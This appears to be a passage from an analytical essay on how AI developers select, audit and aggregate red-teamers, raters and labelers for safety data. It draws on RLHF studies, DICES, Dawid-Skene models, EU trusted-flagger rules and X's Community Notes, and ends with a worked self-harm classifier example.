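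A real test may have a weaker effect. Ouyang and colleagues also hired raters from the same vendors without screening them and did not use their work for training. These raters agreed with each other 77 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the screened raters. If screening had greatly narrowed the range of opinions, the screened raters should have agreed more often. But this comparison does not show how closely either group agreed with the researchers, and raters can agree with each other because they share a view that the researchers reject.

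Researchers also pass on their views through the instructions they give raters. OpenAI told its raters to reward answers that acknowledged uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions with fairly clear answers. OpenAI also told raters to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same rater could therefore prefer different answers at the two stages because the instructions had changed.

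"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" acknowledges that InstructGPT reflects the preferences of its researchers as well as those of its raters and OpenAI's customers. Some of the developer's influence is necessary, because somebody has to write the instructions and reject candidates who don't read the answers. But the developer could test candidates' agreement with its researchers only on comparisons with a verifiable answer, such as which of two summaries invents a fact, and leave out jokes about politicians.

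### Who rates and what changes

Several datasets record who gave each rating, so researchers can measure how much raters' backgrounds matter. DICES, from 2023, collected many opinions on the same few conversations. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a part of DICES in which 123 people each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations, for a total of 43,050 ratings. PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, has more variety, with conversations and ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries.

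*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) summarises the PRISM study as finding that participants' ratings of helpfulness, creativity and fit with their own beliefs differed substantially depending on their culture, age, gender and values. The paper's own analysis found a much weaker effect. It used 6,920 tweets in English and Spanish, each labeled as sexist or not by six people. The raters' gender, age, ethnicity, education and region together explained about 8 percent of the variation in the labels, while the content of the tweets explained far more.

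Mohammadi and colleagues report that some earlier studies found clear links between demographics and labels, while others found hardly any, particularly for gender.

*Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of AI-generated pictures, falls between the two. Women gave the pictures slightly higher harm scores than men did, and non-white raters gave slightly higher scores than white raters. The correlations were about 0.14 and 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The gender difference hardly changed when the researchers removed 350 items about sex or gender, nor did the ethnic difference when they removed 200 items about race or nationality. This suggests that the differences don't arise simply because people object to how pictures depict their own group.

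A small average difference between groups of raters can hide large disagreements about particular items. Suppose two groups agree on 95 of 100 tweets, but the other five contain a word that one group considers harmless and the other considers a slur. Group membership will explain little of the variation in ratings across all 100 tweets, but almost all of it in those five. If the word appears in thousands of a chatbot's conversations, that disagreement matters more than its small effect on the average.

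Some groups are also too small to study. Mohammadi and colleagues excluded 69 of the 725 raters because very few people shared one of their characteristics. Only three raters, for example, identified as Middle Eastern. The exclusion was statistically sensible, since three people are too few to estimate a group's views, but the 8 percent figure doesn't cover the groups they left out.

As with red-teamers, a group of raters that matches the population may not include anyone who knows a rare language. Developers also cannot easily replace missing raters by telling a model to play them. Mohammadi and colleagues gave models demographic personas, such as a woman of a certain age and ethnicity, and found that this often failed to bring the models' labels closer to people's and sometimes made them worse.

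*Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a benchmark for testing models across cultures, recruits local raters. It relied mainly on two outside vendors, but partners in Taiwan, Pakistan and Bangladesh recruited volunteers to judge the data from their own countries. Raters decide separately whether an answer is safe and whether it is culturally appropriate, so a rater in Lahore can mark a joke about a wedding as tasteless without calling it unsafe. The vendors collected different demographic information in different regions, which makes it harder to compare the groups.

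The design of the labeling task can also affect the labels. *AAPOR short course 2026* (2026), slides from a course on survey methods, describes an experiment that collected labels in five ways. The share of posts labeled as offensive ranged from 52 to 59 percent, and the share labeled as hate speech from 27 to 34 percent. A developer investigating a shift in its labels should therefore check the labeling form as well as the labelers.

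Outsiders often can't check either. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 labeling and rating tasks from 1,603 research papers on language technology. The papers frequently reported how they recruited people and how much those people labeled, but often left out training, language skills, pay, demographics and how often the raters agreed, especially when the ratings served to evaluate a model. Reporting improved between 2018 and 2025, but academics have more reason than companies to explain their methods.

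### What a majority vote removes

Developers commonly settle disagreements by majority vote. Suppose 20 percent of a large pool of raters find an answer unsafe. If the developer asks one rater at random, the label will be "unsafe" 20 percent of the time. With three raters, at least two of them have to say so:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, or 10.4 percent

With five raters, at least three have to:

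10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058, or 5.8 percent

Hiring more raters makes the minority's opinion less likely to appear in the final label, even though one person in five still holds it.

Outvoting the minority is what a developer wants if the minority is mistaken. Suppose every rater considers another answer safe, but each presses the wrong button 5 percent of the time. A majority of three will mislabel the answer only 0.7 percent of the time. The vote removes sincere objections in the same way, because it counts only which buttons the raters pressed.

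If the threshold were lowered so that one objection out of three was enough, the answer that a fifth of the pool finds unsafe would be labeled unsafe 49 percent of the time. But the answer that everybody considers safe would also be labeled unsafe 14 percent of the time, purely through rating mistakes.

It also matters whether the 20 percent are scattered among all kinds of people or belong to one community. Suppose a quarter of the pool comes from a community in which 80 percent find the answer unsafe, and nobody else does. Three raters chosen at random from the pool will still label it unsafe only 10.4 percent of the time, while three raters from the community would do so 90 percent of the time. If the answer contains an insult aimed at that community, the community's raters probably understand it better. If it only criticises the community's leaders, the developer may have good reason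 to prefer the random raters.

Keeping the individual votes would at least let the developer see that raters disagreed and that it had a decision to make. With 123 raters, as in DICES, it could estimate the share of objectors to within about seven percentage points. Ouyang and colleagues used only one rater per comparison in most cases because of the cost, so they could rarely tell whether a particular choice was controversial.

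Oesterling and colleagues looked for opinions that majority voting had removed from DICES. They trained simple models to imitate how different groups labeled the conversations, then compared the rules the models learned. For most demographic groups, they found rules that identified conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. A classifier trained only on the majority's labels would not learn that these groups had objected.

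### Students and models as classifier labelers

Safety classifiers often learn from a single label for each example, harmful or harmless, so someone has to decide the difficult cases. For the dataset in *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026), six university students did this by labeling prompts as part of their coursework. The students were about 20 to 25 years old, came from several countries and had studied language technology.

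Ferrao and colleagues took the prompts from WildGuardMix, a widely used safety dataset, and chose ones that were hard for existing classifiers, such as requests for dangerous information inside a fictional story. For each prompt, the student wrote a sentence about what the user wanted and marked it as completely safe, uncertain but safe, uncertain but harmful, or completely harmful. This took a median of 57 seconds per prompt. After removing unusable prompts, the researchers had 1,724 labels for 1,275 prompts.

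When two students labeled the same prompt, their agreement had a kappa of 0.55, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each student had marked half the prompts as harmful, that kappa would mean they agreed about 78 percent of the time. One student marked a prompt asking for an insult for someone with a hairy back as completely harmful. Another student could easily have called it unkind but harmless.

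The students also disagreed with WildGuardMix's original labels on 27.5 percent of the prompts. In 15.2 percent of cases the original label was safe and the students considered the prompt harmful, and in 12.3 percent it was the reverse. The dataset as a whole is probably more reliable than these figures suggest, because the researchers had deliberately picked borderline prompts.

The students' labels were somewhat more useful for training than the original ones. In one experiment, switching to them raised the classifier's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.800 to 0.811. Adding the students' descriptions of what users wanted raised it to 0.822. Six careful people can improve on a large dataset's labels, but the gain is small and does not show that they labeled any particular prompt correctly.

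Ferrao and colleagues divided the prompts by how harmful the existing classifiers rated them and gave each student one part of the range. This covered the whole range evenly. But if the student with the prompts closest to "harmful" was unusually strict, the new classifier may have learned that strictness for those prompts. Assigning the prompts at random would have spread each student's labeling habits across the dataset.

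Developers increasingly use models as labelers because they are faster and cheaper than people and do not get tired. Models also disagree with one another. Oesterling and colleagues had five models label responses as safe or unsafe, using the part of BeaverTails, another safety dataset, that covers drugs, weapons and banned substances. Every pair of models, including pairs made by the same company, disagreed on 10 to 20 percent of the responses.

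If two models disagree on 15 percent of 100,000 responses, switching from one to the other changes 15,000 labels. Choosing a model therefore means choosing a labeler, although a company may treat it as a software purchase. The models compared were two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and three small models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Stronger models may agree more often, but they could still be wrong, since models with similar training data can make the same mistakes.

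When people check a model's labels, the result depends on who they are. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), participants corrected emissions data that an AI system had extracted into tables. Those with a more favorable view of AI missed more of its errors. Those with a less favorable view sometimes corrected entries that were already right, but they were more accurate overall. Every entry in this task had a correct answer, but a checker who trusts AI may be at least as likely to accept its judgment about whether a joke is harmful. A company that recruits AI enthusiasts to supervise its labeling model could therefore end up with lenient checkers.

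### Labels written from a policy

A developer can also have a model write both the examples and their labels, as Anthropic did for the Constitutional Classifiers that its red-teamers attacked. Sharma and colleagues started with a "constitution", a list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content. In their example about chemical weapons, the constitution permits explaining high-school chemistry but prohibits purifying restricted chemicals.

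A model without safety training then wrote questions covering all the categories, along with harmless and harmful answers. Another model filtered out the first model's refusals. The researchers used models to translate and paraphrase the examples and disguise them with known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers would also recognise a prohibited question in French or inside a story.

Here the model writes each text to fit a category chosen in advance, so a text written to be harmful is labeled harmful. The company needs far fewer labelers than in ordinary labeling, where a person reads each existing text and decides which category it belongs to.

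Most of the labelers' influence moves to whoever writes the policy, where a single omission can affect thousands of examples instead of only those one careless labeler sees. Suppose the permitted list includes "explaining how a pesticide works" but not how to treat pesticide poisoning. The model might write few harmless questions about treatment, and the classifier might block a doctor's question because it mentions symptoms and doses.

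The labeling model's maker also influences the labels, because the policy leaves some details open. "Purifying restricted chemicals" could cover a vague remark about filtering or only a full procedure, and the model's training affects which it writes. Anthropic used its own models, so it controlled both the policy and the labeler. A company that uses another developer's model builds that developer's ideas of harm into its classifier, perhaps without noticing. An update to the model could change the labels even if the policy stayed the same.

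People still supply some of the data. The classifiers also learned from a pool of harmless texts. Sharma and colleagues collected data for this pool from outside contractors instead of using customers' conversations, so the contractors help determine what the classifiers treat as normal. If none of them works in a laboratory, the classifiers may flag a chemist's routine questions.

An important advantage of this method over paying people to label texts one by one is that the policy is written down, so outsiders can read and criticise it if the developer publishes it. Anthropic published its constitutions with the study. When the policy changes, the developer can also generate new examples and retrain the classifier, without finding thousands of old labels that followed the previous rule. But readers cannot tell from the policy alone how the model interpreted it. They would also need to see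 a sample of the examples, particularly those close to the line between permitted and prohibited.

### Error, unclear policy and differing values

People and models can disagree about a label because one of them made an error, the policy is unclear, or their values differ. Oesterling and colleagues found all three causes in the DICES dataset, and each needs a different remedy.

Raters in DICES had to judge only the chatbot's responses. Some misunderstood the task and marked a conversation as unsafe because the user had written something hateful, even though the chatbot had responded safely. A developer can reduce such errors with clearer instructions, practice examples and checks on raters' work, and a majority vote will remove many of the rest.

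Other raters understood the task but had no rule for some cases. When a user said something offensive, the chatbot sometimes changed the subject. The experts who wrote the reference labels considered this safe, while some raters thought the chatbot should have objected. They also disagreed about friendly follow-up questions, which could encourage a user to continue. Retraining these raters would be unfair because the policy did not cover these cases. The developer has to decide whether changing the subject is good enough and add that decision to the policy.

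Some disagreements between raters reflect different values. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth was flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot replied warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to consider the reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, a chatbot suggested tea for a cough, and raters with a college degree objected more often than those without one. Oesterling and colleagues do not claim that age or education caused these differences. They chose these conversations because the groups differed on them, so the examples do not show how often such differences occur.

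Neither training nor a clearer rule will settle whether a chatbot should correct a user who believes the Earth is flat. Somebody has to decide whose opinion should count, or whether users should be able to choose how argumentative the chatbot is. The developer should recognize that it is making a decision, whether it asks experts, consults the people most affected or relies on its own judgment.

The causes overlap in practice. A policy against "offensive language" leaves unclear whether a history teacher may quote a slur, and whoever clarifies the wording has to choose between sparing readers the slur and letting a class see the original source.

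A developer can still separate the causes of disagreement to some extent by dealing with them in order. Suppose raters disagree about 100 answers. The developer explains the task again and has them relabel the answers, which resolves 40 disagreements that were probably errors. It then adds a rule about changing the subject, which resolves another 35. The remaining 25 are the most likely to involve values.

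This procedure can underestimate differences in values, because raters may follow a new rule that they think is wrong. It would help to ask raters first whether an answer breaks the written policy, and then whether they themselves consider it harmful. If all five raters say that an answer complies with the policy and three of them consider it harmful, their policy labels agree, but the developer has a reason to reconsider the policy.

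## Selection rules that carry over to AI safety data

When raters disagree because their values differ, the developer has to decide whose judgment to use. Platforms have made similar choices about flaggers for more than a decade, and regulators now make them too. The table compares trusted flaggers under the DSA with the people who supply data to AI developers.

| | Trusted flaggers | Red-teamers | Raters | Classifier labelers |
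|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | National regulators | Mostly the developer | Data vendors and the developer | The developer, a vendor or researchers |
| Who pays | Governments, donors, members, sometimes platforms | The developer, or nobody | The developer, often through a vendor | The developer or a research project |
| Who checks | The platform checks notices, the regulator checks the flagger | The developer's staff, contractors or models | Researchers, managers and other raters | Other labelers, experts or models |
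| Who can contest | Authors of removed posts, and flaggers whose notices fail | Testers can object, but the developer decides | Nobody has a standard procedure | Nobody has a standard procedure |
| What is published | Names, fields and yearly totals | Selected findings and some backgrounds | Usually very little | Sometimes the policy or the dataset |

Only trusted flaggers have an outside body that routinely selects them. The UK's planned authorisation of testers for illegal sexual material would be a narrow exception.

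### Where the analogy breaks down

Trusted flaggers apply national and EU law, which neither they nor the platforms wrote. If a flagger and a platform disagree about whether a post is a criminal insult in Germany, a German court can decide. AI developers mostly write their own standards, and no court can decide whether a chatbot should have changed the subject when a user said something offensive.

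A developer can also change its standard, which changes how accurate its suppliers appear. Suppose experts uphold 90 of a labeler's 100 "harassment" labels under the January policy. In February the developer narrows its definition of harassment, and 15 of those 90 no longer fit. The labeler's precision is 75 percent under the new policy, although the labeler has done nothing differently. An audit therefore has to judge each label by the policy that applied when the label was made.

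YouTube's Priority Flaggers report violations of rules that YouTube wrote, so their program is the closer precedent for working under a private standard. The DSA is the better precedent for selection by an outside body.

Appeals are harder to carry over. The author of a removed post can find out about the removal and challenge it, but a training label usually has no identifiable affected person. For example, a labeler might wrongly mark a question about medication as a sign of self-harm. A contractor or a model may have written the question, and the mistake affects users who later ask similar questions and never see the label. Those users can still object when the classifier interrupts their conversation, so a developer could accept appeals at that stage and look for groups of mistakes that come from the same labels.

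Child protection hotlines cannot publish the images they report, but they do publish their procedures and the number of images that platforms removed. Some AI findings, such as a working jailbreak, are also unsafe to publish. Developers could publish similar figures about red-teaming, but somebody independent would still have to examine the evidence.

### Limiting trust to a stated field

Article 22 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, gives priority to trusted flaggers "acting within their designated area of expertise". Ireland's regulator also tells them to flag only within that area. Organisations interviewed by Sekwenz and colleagues kept strictly to their areas, even when people contacted them about other content.

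A developer could give a chemist's findings extra weight on dangerous syntheses but not on political bias. It would have to record each supplier's field alongside the data and check that the supplier has the expertise. Three of the seven organisations in the interview study had registered for more areas than they listed on their own websites.

Fields also take time to define, and new problems may not fit any of them. Sekwenz and colleagues warn that the DSA scheme does little to help new causes gain a trusted flagger. The strongest objection to using fields in red-teaming is that testers are valuable partly because they notice things nobody asked about. The people Anthropic recruited to break its classifiers also found faults in its grading.

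The developer can avoid most of this problem by limiting the extra trust to each supplier's field while still accepting reports on other subjects. If the chemist notices political bias, a specialist in that subject should check the report as carefully as one from any other user. I infer this from how priority works under the DSA, and I know of no comparison of red teams with and without such fields.

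### Separating selection from the party being tested

A regulator awards trusted flagger status, and applicants must be independent of platforms. One organisation told Sekwenz and colleagues that it had to prove its platform funding was zero or negligible. The draft guidelines also advise against giving the status to government authorities that can order removals.

For AI, this would mean that someone other than the developer chooses the testers. It matters most for tests that help decide whether a model is safe enough to release, because the developer has a financial interest in the result. It would make little sense for the tens of thousands of raters who supply ordinary training data, because a developer has to make many choices about how its product talks, and an outside body could hardly approve every contractor.

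Outside selection is slow and takes expertise. A body that chose red-teamers would need staff who understood both the models and the dangers.

Formal separation can also leave conflicts of interest in place, an objection GNI raises about police investigators. For example, a tester chosen by a government institute may hope for a job at the developer. The selecting body would have to ask testers about their other work and agree with the developer in advance on access to unreleased models. The conflict of interest is real, but the claim that outside selection would produce better findings is an inference.

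### Auditing a random sample blind

The DSA does not require regulators to check random samples of trusted flaggers' notices. The closest platform precedents are the random samples that YouTube and Meta use to measure violations, and a feature of Community Notes on X. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) explains that X occasionally shows contributors randomly selected notes and marks the resulting ratings in its public data. People who come across a note in their own feed are more likely to have a prior opinion about its subject than people shown one at random.

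A developer could similarly take a random sample of everything a supplier submitted, including items the developer rejected, and have outside specialists judge it blind. This would estimate the supplier's precision rather than its action rate.

The auditor can describe its uncertainty with a Beta distribution, which assigns a plausibility to every possible precision between 0 and 100 percent. It has two parameters, a and b, and an average of a ÷ (a + b). Each correct case adds one to a, and each wrong case adds one to b:

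Beta(a, b) → Beta(a + correct cases, b + wrong cases)

Suppose the auditor starts with Beta(1, 1), which treats every precision as equally plausible. It checks 50 cases and finds 45 correct, so the distribution becomes Beta(46, 6). The estimated precision is 46 ÷ 52, or 88 percent, with a 95 percent probability that the true figure is between about 79 and 96 percent.

The starting values can also represent a supplier's reputation. An auditor who begins with Beta(90, 10) counts that reputation as 100 earlier cases, 90 of them correct. If only 35 of the next 50 cases are correct, the estimate falls to 83 percent. An auditor who started with Beta(1, 1) would estimate 69 percent from the same cases. Auditors should therefore publish their starting values, and use strong ones only if they come from real audits.

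To estimate a precision near 90 percent to within 3 percentage points at 95 percent confidence, the auditor needs about 384 random cases:

n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 384

The 1.96 comes from the 95 percent confidence level. A margin of 5 points would require about 138 cases. The auditor can also check somewhat fewer cases if the supplier has submitted only a few thousand items. For the 1,946 removal requests that e-Enfance sent as a trusted flagger in 2025, about 321 would be enough at the original margin.

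How long the checking takes depends on the kind of case. If a legal notice takes an hour to check, 384 of them will take nearly ten working weeks. The students who labeled prompts for a safety classifier took a median of 57 seconds per prompt, so 384 prompts at that speed would take about six hours. The auditor also needs a separate sample for each category in which it wants this accuracy.

A more basic objection is that the auditors may make the same mistakes as the supplier. If both consider a coded insult harmless, the auditors will mark the wrong label as correct. For questions of taste or values, there may be no correct answer. The sampling mathematics is well established, but it only estimates how often these auditors would agree with the supplier. Whether agreement is evidence that the labels are right depends on who the auditors are.

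### Capping one supplier's share within a category

Platform law doesn't limit how many reports in a category can come from one trusted flagger. The closest thing to such a limit is in *How to protect fundamental rights when appointing Trusted Flaggers* (2023), where the digital rights network EDRi asks regulators to ensure a reasonable balance of organisations and not to exclude small NGOs that lack resources. EDRi also opposes choosing flaggers on a first-come, first-served basis.

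Community Notes shows how quickly one supplier can become dominant. X has admitted AI note writers since September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that one AI writer, the Community Writer, produced 41 percent of the notes proposed in June 2026 and 52 percent of the notes that users rated helpful enough to publish. The company behind X runs this writer, although the writer has to use the same public interface as its competitors.

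A cap can be hard to meet without discarding a lot of data. In the earlier example, one supplier provided 2,000 of the 2,500 labels for hate speech in one language. To bring that supplier's share down to 40 percent, the developer would have to discard 1,667 of the supplier's labels or get 2,500 more from others. In a language with few speakers, the developer might not find anyone else to provide them.

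The other suppliers may also be worse. If the main supplier is right 95 percent of the time and the others 75 percent, the original mixture is 91 percent correct. With a 40 percent cap, only 83 percent of the labels would be correct. Instead of discarding labels automatically, the developer could start an audit when a supplier exceeds the cap, and pay a second supplier to label some of the same items. No evidence from platforms supports a particular percentage, so both the cap and its level are inferences.

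### Comparing suppliers with the Dawid-Skene model

When several suppliers label the same items, their disagreements are evidence of how reliable each one is. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to use this evidence. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), they wanted to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers.

The Dawid-Skene model assumes that every item has one true label, which nobody has to know in advance. Each supplier has a confusion matrix, a table of how often it gives each label when a particular label is true. A supplier might recognise 95 percent of harmful items but wrongly flag 20 percent of safe ones. For each possible true label, the model calculates a score:

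score = log(how common the label is) + the sum of log(how likely each supplier's answer would be)

The model selects the label with the highest score. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that this is straightforward if the confusion matrices are known, but in practice the model has to estimate them.

It does this by repeating two steps, described in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026). It first uses its current estimates of the suppliers' reliability to calculate the probability that each label is correct. It then uses those probabilities to revise the estimates. Suppliers that often agree with the probable answers gain weight, and the steps repeat until the estimates stabilize.

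Suppose harmful and safe items are equally common. Supplier A is right 95 percent of the time, while B and C are right 60 percent of the time. A calls an item harmful, and the other two call it safe. A majority vote would choose "safe", but the odds that the item is harmful are:

(0.95 ÷ 0.05) × (0.40 ÷ 0.60)² ≈ 8.4 to 1

The model would therefore label it harmful with a probability of about 89 percent.

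Simulations support this advantage. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated five expert and seven mediocre labelers, with three labels for each item. Dawid-Skene recovered 88.7 percent of the true labels and majority voting recovered 85.4 percent. The gap was wider in another simulation, where labelers' error rates depended on the true class. Dawid-Skene recovered 88.1 percent there and majority voting 79.4 percent. Safety labels probably have errors of this kind, because cautious labelers flag too much and lenient ones miss too much.

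The Dawid-Skene model assumes that each item has one true label, which is a problem when people disagree about values. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) tested the model on the DICES conversations and found that it lost the distribution of opinions the researchers wanted to preserve. If a fifth of raters sincerely object to a joke, the model will tend to treat their objections as errors.

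### When suppliers share an error

Dawid-Skene also assumes that suppliers make mistakes independently. Suppose supplier A is right 80 percent of the time, and suppliers B and C are each right 75 percent of the time. B and C are the same model under two brand names, so they always give the same answer. They call an item safe, and A calls it harmful.

If the calculation treats B and C as independent, the odds that the item is safe are 3 × 3 × 0.25, or 2.25 to 1. But the second of their two votes adds no information. Counting the two votes as one gives 3 × 0.25, or 0.75 to 1, so "harmful" is the better answer.

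This example takes the suppliers' accuracy as known. If Dawid-Skene has to estimate it from their labels, it can do even worse. The simplest explanation for B and C always agreeing is that both are always right. A agrees with them on only 65 percent of items, so the model may estimate that A, the best of the three, is the least accurate.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, give an example with three labelers in which a calculation that assumes the labelers are independent gives the wrong label a probability close to 1. The model they propose allows for links between labelers and did better than the older methods on three real datasets labeled by AI models.

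The size of the problem depends on how accurate the suppliers are and how closely their errors are related. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two judges both accept a false claim:

shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each judge accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 10 and 5 percent, both judges accept 0.5 percent of false claims if their errors are independent, and about 2.5 percent if the correlation is 0.3. The maximum is 5 percent, which occurs when the weaker judge accepts every false claim that the better judge accepts.

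Using a model from a different company may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families by reading their judgments from their internal activity. With one method, the correlation between errors was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But pairs from different families still jointly accepted 8.9 percent of false claims, compared with 9.8 percent for pairs from the same family. With another method, pairs from different families did slightly worse.

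Checking for contradictions can reveal some shared errors without human labels. If two models both mark "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72" as true, they share at least one mistake. But if both mark only the false statement as true, their answers are consistent and the check misses their shared errors.

A blind audit can provide the missing outside information. *VGGSounder* (2025), a dataset for testing models on sound and video, used trusted labels in its Dawid-Skene calculation. It fixed the answers for items with five independent annotations and used them to set each labeler's initial error rates. In the example above, the developer would learn from audited items that B and C are right only 75 percent of the time, but would still need to recognise that their two votes should count as one.

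### Making status expire

Audits and comparisons describe a supplier's past work, which may be a poor guide to its work after key staff leave. Coimisiún na Meán (2025) awards trusted flagger status for three years and then reviews whether to renew it, although the DSA sets no such term.

Community Notes reviews its AI writers much more often. A new writer has to pass automated quality checks on its 50 most recent notes before contributors see any of its work. Its daily quota then depends on its hit rate, which is its helpful notes minus its unhelpful ones, divided by its total notes. X normally calculates this over 14 days and leaves out notes that few people have rated. A hit rate of 10 percent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 percent allows the maximum of 500. According to Miller and colleagues, 65 accounts began the entry process, 32 submitted notes for rating, and 19 of those were still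 active.

Renewing a human organisation's status can take much more work than an automatic review. If a renewal took 200 hours, as one trusted flagger's first application did, an organisation that spends ten hours a week on flagging would lose about 13 percent of that time over three years to a single renewal. A short renewal form based on audit results would take less time.

The strongest objection to expiring status is that suppliers will try to please whoever renews it. A red-teamer whose contract ends every six months may hesitate to embarrass the developer. Expiry protects the public only if someone other than the developer decides on renewal, or if the criteria are fixed in advance. Even fixed criteria can reward conformity. The Community Writer uses a model trained on what raters previously found helpful, which helps it write acceptable notes but may discourage unfamiliar ones. Regulators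 and platforms already use expiry, but its effect on accuracy is still an inference.

### How Community Notes rewards unlikely agreement

An AI writer on X cannot publish a note by producing many similar reports or by winning a simple majority. The note needs support from people who usually disagree. X's main algorithm learns each rater's viewpoint from past ratings and predicts how that person will rate a note:

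predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Ratings are 0, 0.5 or 1. Suppose two notes each get 20 "helpful" ratings, the first from one political side only and the second from both. The algorithm attributes much of the first note's support to shared viewpoint. Viewpoint cannot explain the second note's support, so that note gets a higher helpfulness score. To be classed as helpful, a note generally needs a score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint close enough to the middle.

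The algorithm also requires a certain number of ratings. According to Laprevotte, it effectively starts every note with about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness. So a note with ten real ratings needs an average rating of about 0.76, after adjusting for raters' generosity and viewpoint, while a note with 50 needs only about 0.47.

This caution protects against small groups and lucky early ratings, but it leaves most notes unpublished. X published 91,670 (11 percent) of the 857,256 notes that users and AI writers created between November 2025 and August 2026. Meta reported publishing 6 percent of notes in its own version. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that 87.9 percent of health-related notes never got enough votes for a verdict.

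Notes also take a long time to appear. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that notes took a median of 6.2 hours and an average of 21.7 hours to be rated helpful after they were written. Laprevotte cites an average of 26 hours from the original post to the note's publication, by which time most misleading posts have passed their peak.

Miller and colleagues report that AI writers helped raise the daily number of published notes by 86 percent between September 2025 and September 2026. On posts where the Community Writer and another writer both proposed notes, the Community Writer was first 60 percent of the time, not counting notes it later deleted. People still have to rate the notes, though. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) found that submissions grew 1.59 times from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by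 35 percent. Together, these figures suggest that the total number of ratings hardly changed.

A less demanding rule could publish more notes. Laprevotte tested one that publishes a note if, on eight measures, its support is at least as strong as that of five notes X had already published. On past data, this added 35,945 notes. Randomly selected raters found them about as helpful as the notes that only X's algorithm had chosen. When the rule and the algorithm published the same note, the rule was faster by a median of 0.9 hours.

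In Laprevotte's simulated attacks, adding the new rule to X's system also made it easier for manipulators to get notes published but harder to suppress them. Five accounts working together could get 17.7 percent of their chosen notes published, up from 4.0 percent, while a single account could suppress 5.6 percent of its targets, down from 24.4 percent. A developer that used ratings in this way would have to decide which kind of manipulation worried it more.

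Rewarding agreement between people who usually disagree could help a developer judge whether an answer about a divisive political subject is fair. It is less suitable when only one group has the necessary knowledge. If young people recognise a phrase as a reference to self-harm and older people do not, waiting for both groups to agree would leave the phrase unlabeled. X has tested its method extensively on corrections to posts, but its suitability for AI safety labels is an inference.

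### Choosing suppliers for a self-harm classifier

Suppose a developer wants a classifier that recognises when a chatbot user may be at risk of self-harm. The classifier should catch indirect signs of danger without flagging a nurse's question, a novelist's scene or someone's account of recovery. The developer needs red-teamers, raters and labelers, and should look for different qualities in each.

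Red-teamers should have varied ways of finding faults. Suppose three candidates test an early version. The first finds 30 faults. The second finds 28, but the first also found 26 of those. The third finds only 12, but ten of them are new. If we hired the two with the highest totals, they would find 32 faults between them, while the first and third would find 40. The first might be a security researcher who hides a request by splitting it across several messages, and the third a youth worker who knows current slang.

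The developer should judge a candidate partly by whether they find problems the rest of the team misses. The developer could pay candidates for a short trial and compare their findings. It should also let a clinician outside the company choose some of the team, because its own staff may not know which kinds of expertise they lack.

Raters should include the people the chatbot's answers affect. They can judge whether a reply feels supportive or dismissive, and a policy expert has no special authority on that question. If 2 percent of users have recent experience of self-harm, a random group of 400 raters will include about eight such people. An estimate of their views could be off by about 35 percentage points, compared with about 10 points if there were 100 of them. The developer can recruit the extra raters and still weight the group at 2 percent when it estimates the views of all users.

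The work may distress them, so they need to be able to skip conversations or stop without losing pay. Relatives, clinicians and people from different cultures may also notice risks they miss. If these groups disagree, the developer should keep their ratings separate and explain how it chose between them.

Labelers have to apply the resulting policy consistently. Overall accuracy is a poor way to choose them, because if only 5 percent of conversations show a risk, a labeler who marks every one as safe will be 95 percent accurate. A better entry test might contain 100 risky and 100 safe conversations, with labels that experts have already agreed on.

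| | Labeler P | Labeler Q |
|---|---|---|
| Risky conversations missed | 4 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| Safe conversations wrongly flagged | 12 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Overall accuracy | 92% | 92% |

P suits a policy that treats a missed risk as far worse than an unnecessary offer of help. The developer can also give labelers some conversations twice, a few weeks apart, to see whether they decide the same way. Labelers who think the policy is wrong should be able to say so separately from their labels, since consistent labels and honest objections are both useful.

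The five rules would then govern how the developer uses these suppliers. The evidence for the main recommendations varies:

| Recommendation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Choose red-teamers for different findings | Inference from how their findings overlap |
| Recruit extra raters from affected groups | Partly tested: groups rated some DICES conversations differently, but the effect on this classifier is an inference |
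| Choose labelers for consistent use of a policy | Partly tested: careful relabeling slightly improved another safety classifier |
| Limit each supplier's extra trust to its field | Established in EU platform law; the benefit for AI is an inference |
| Let outsiders choose some testers and the auditors | Established in EU platform law; the benefit for AI is an inference |
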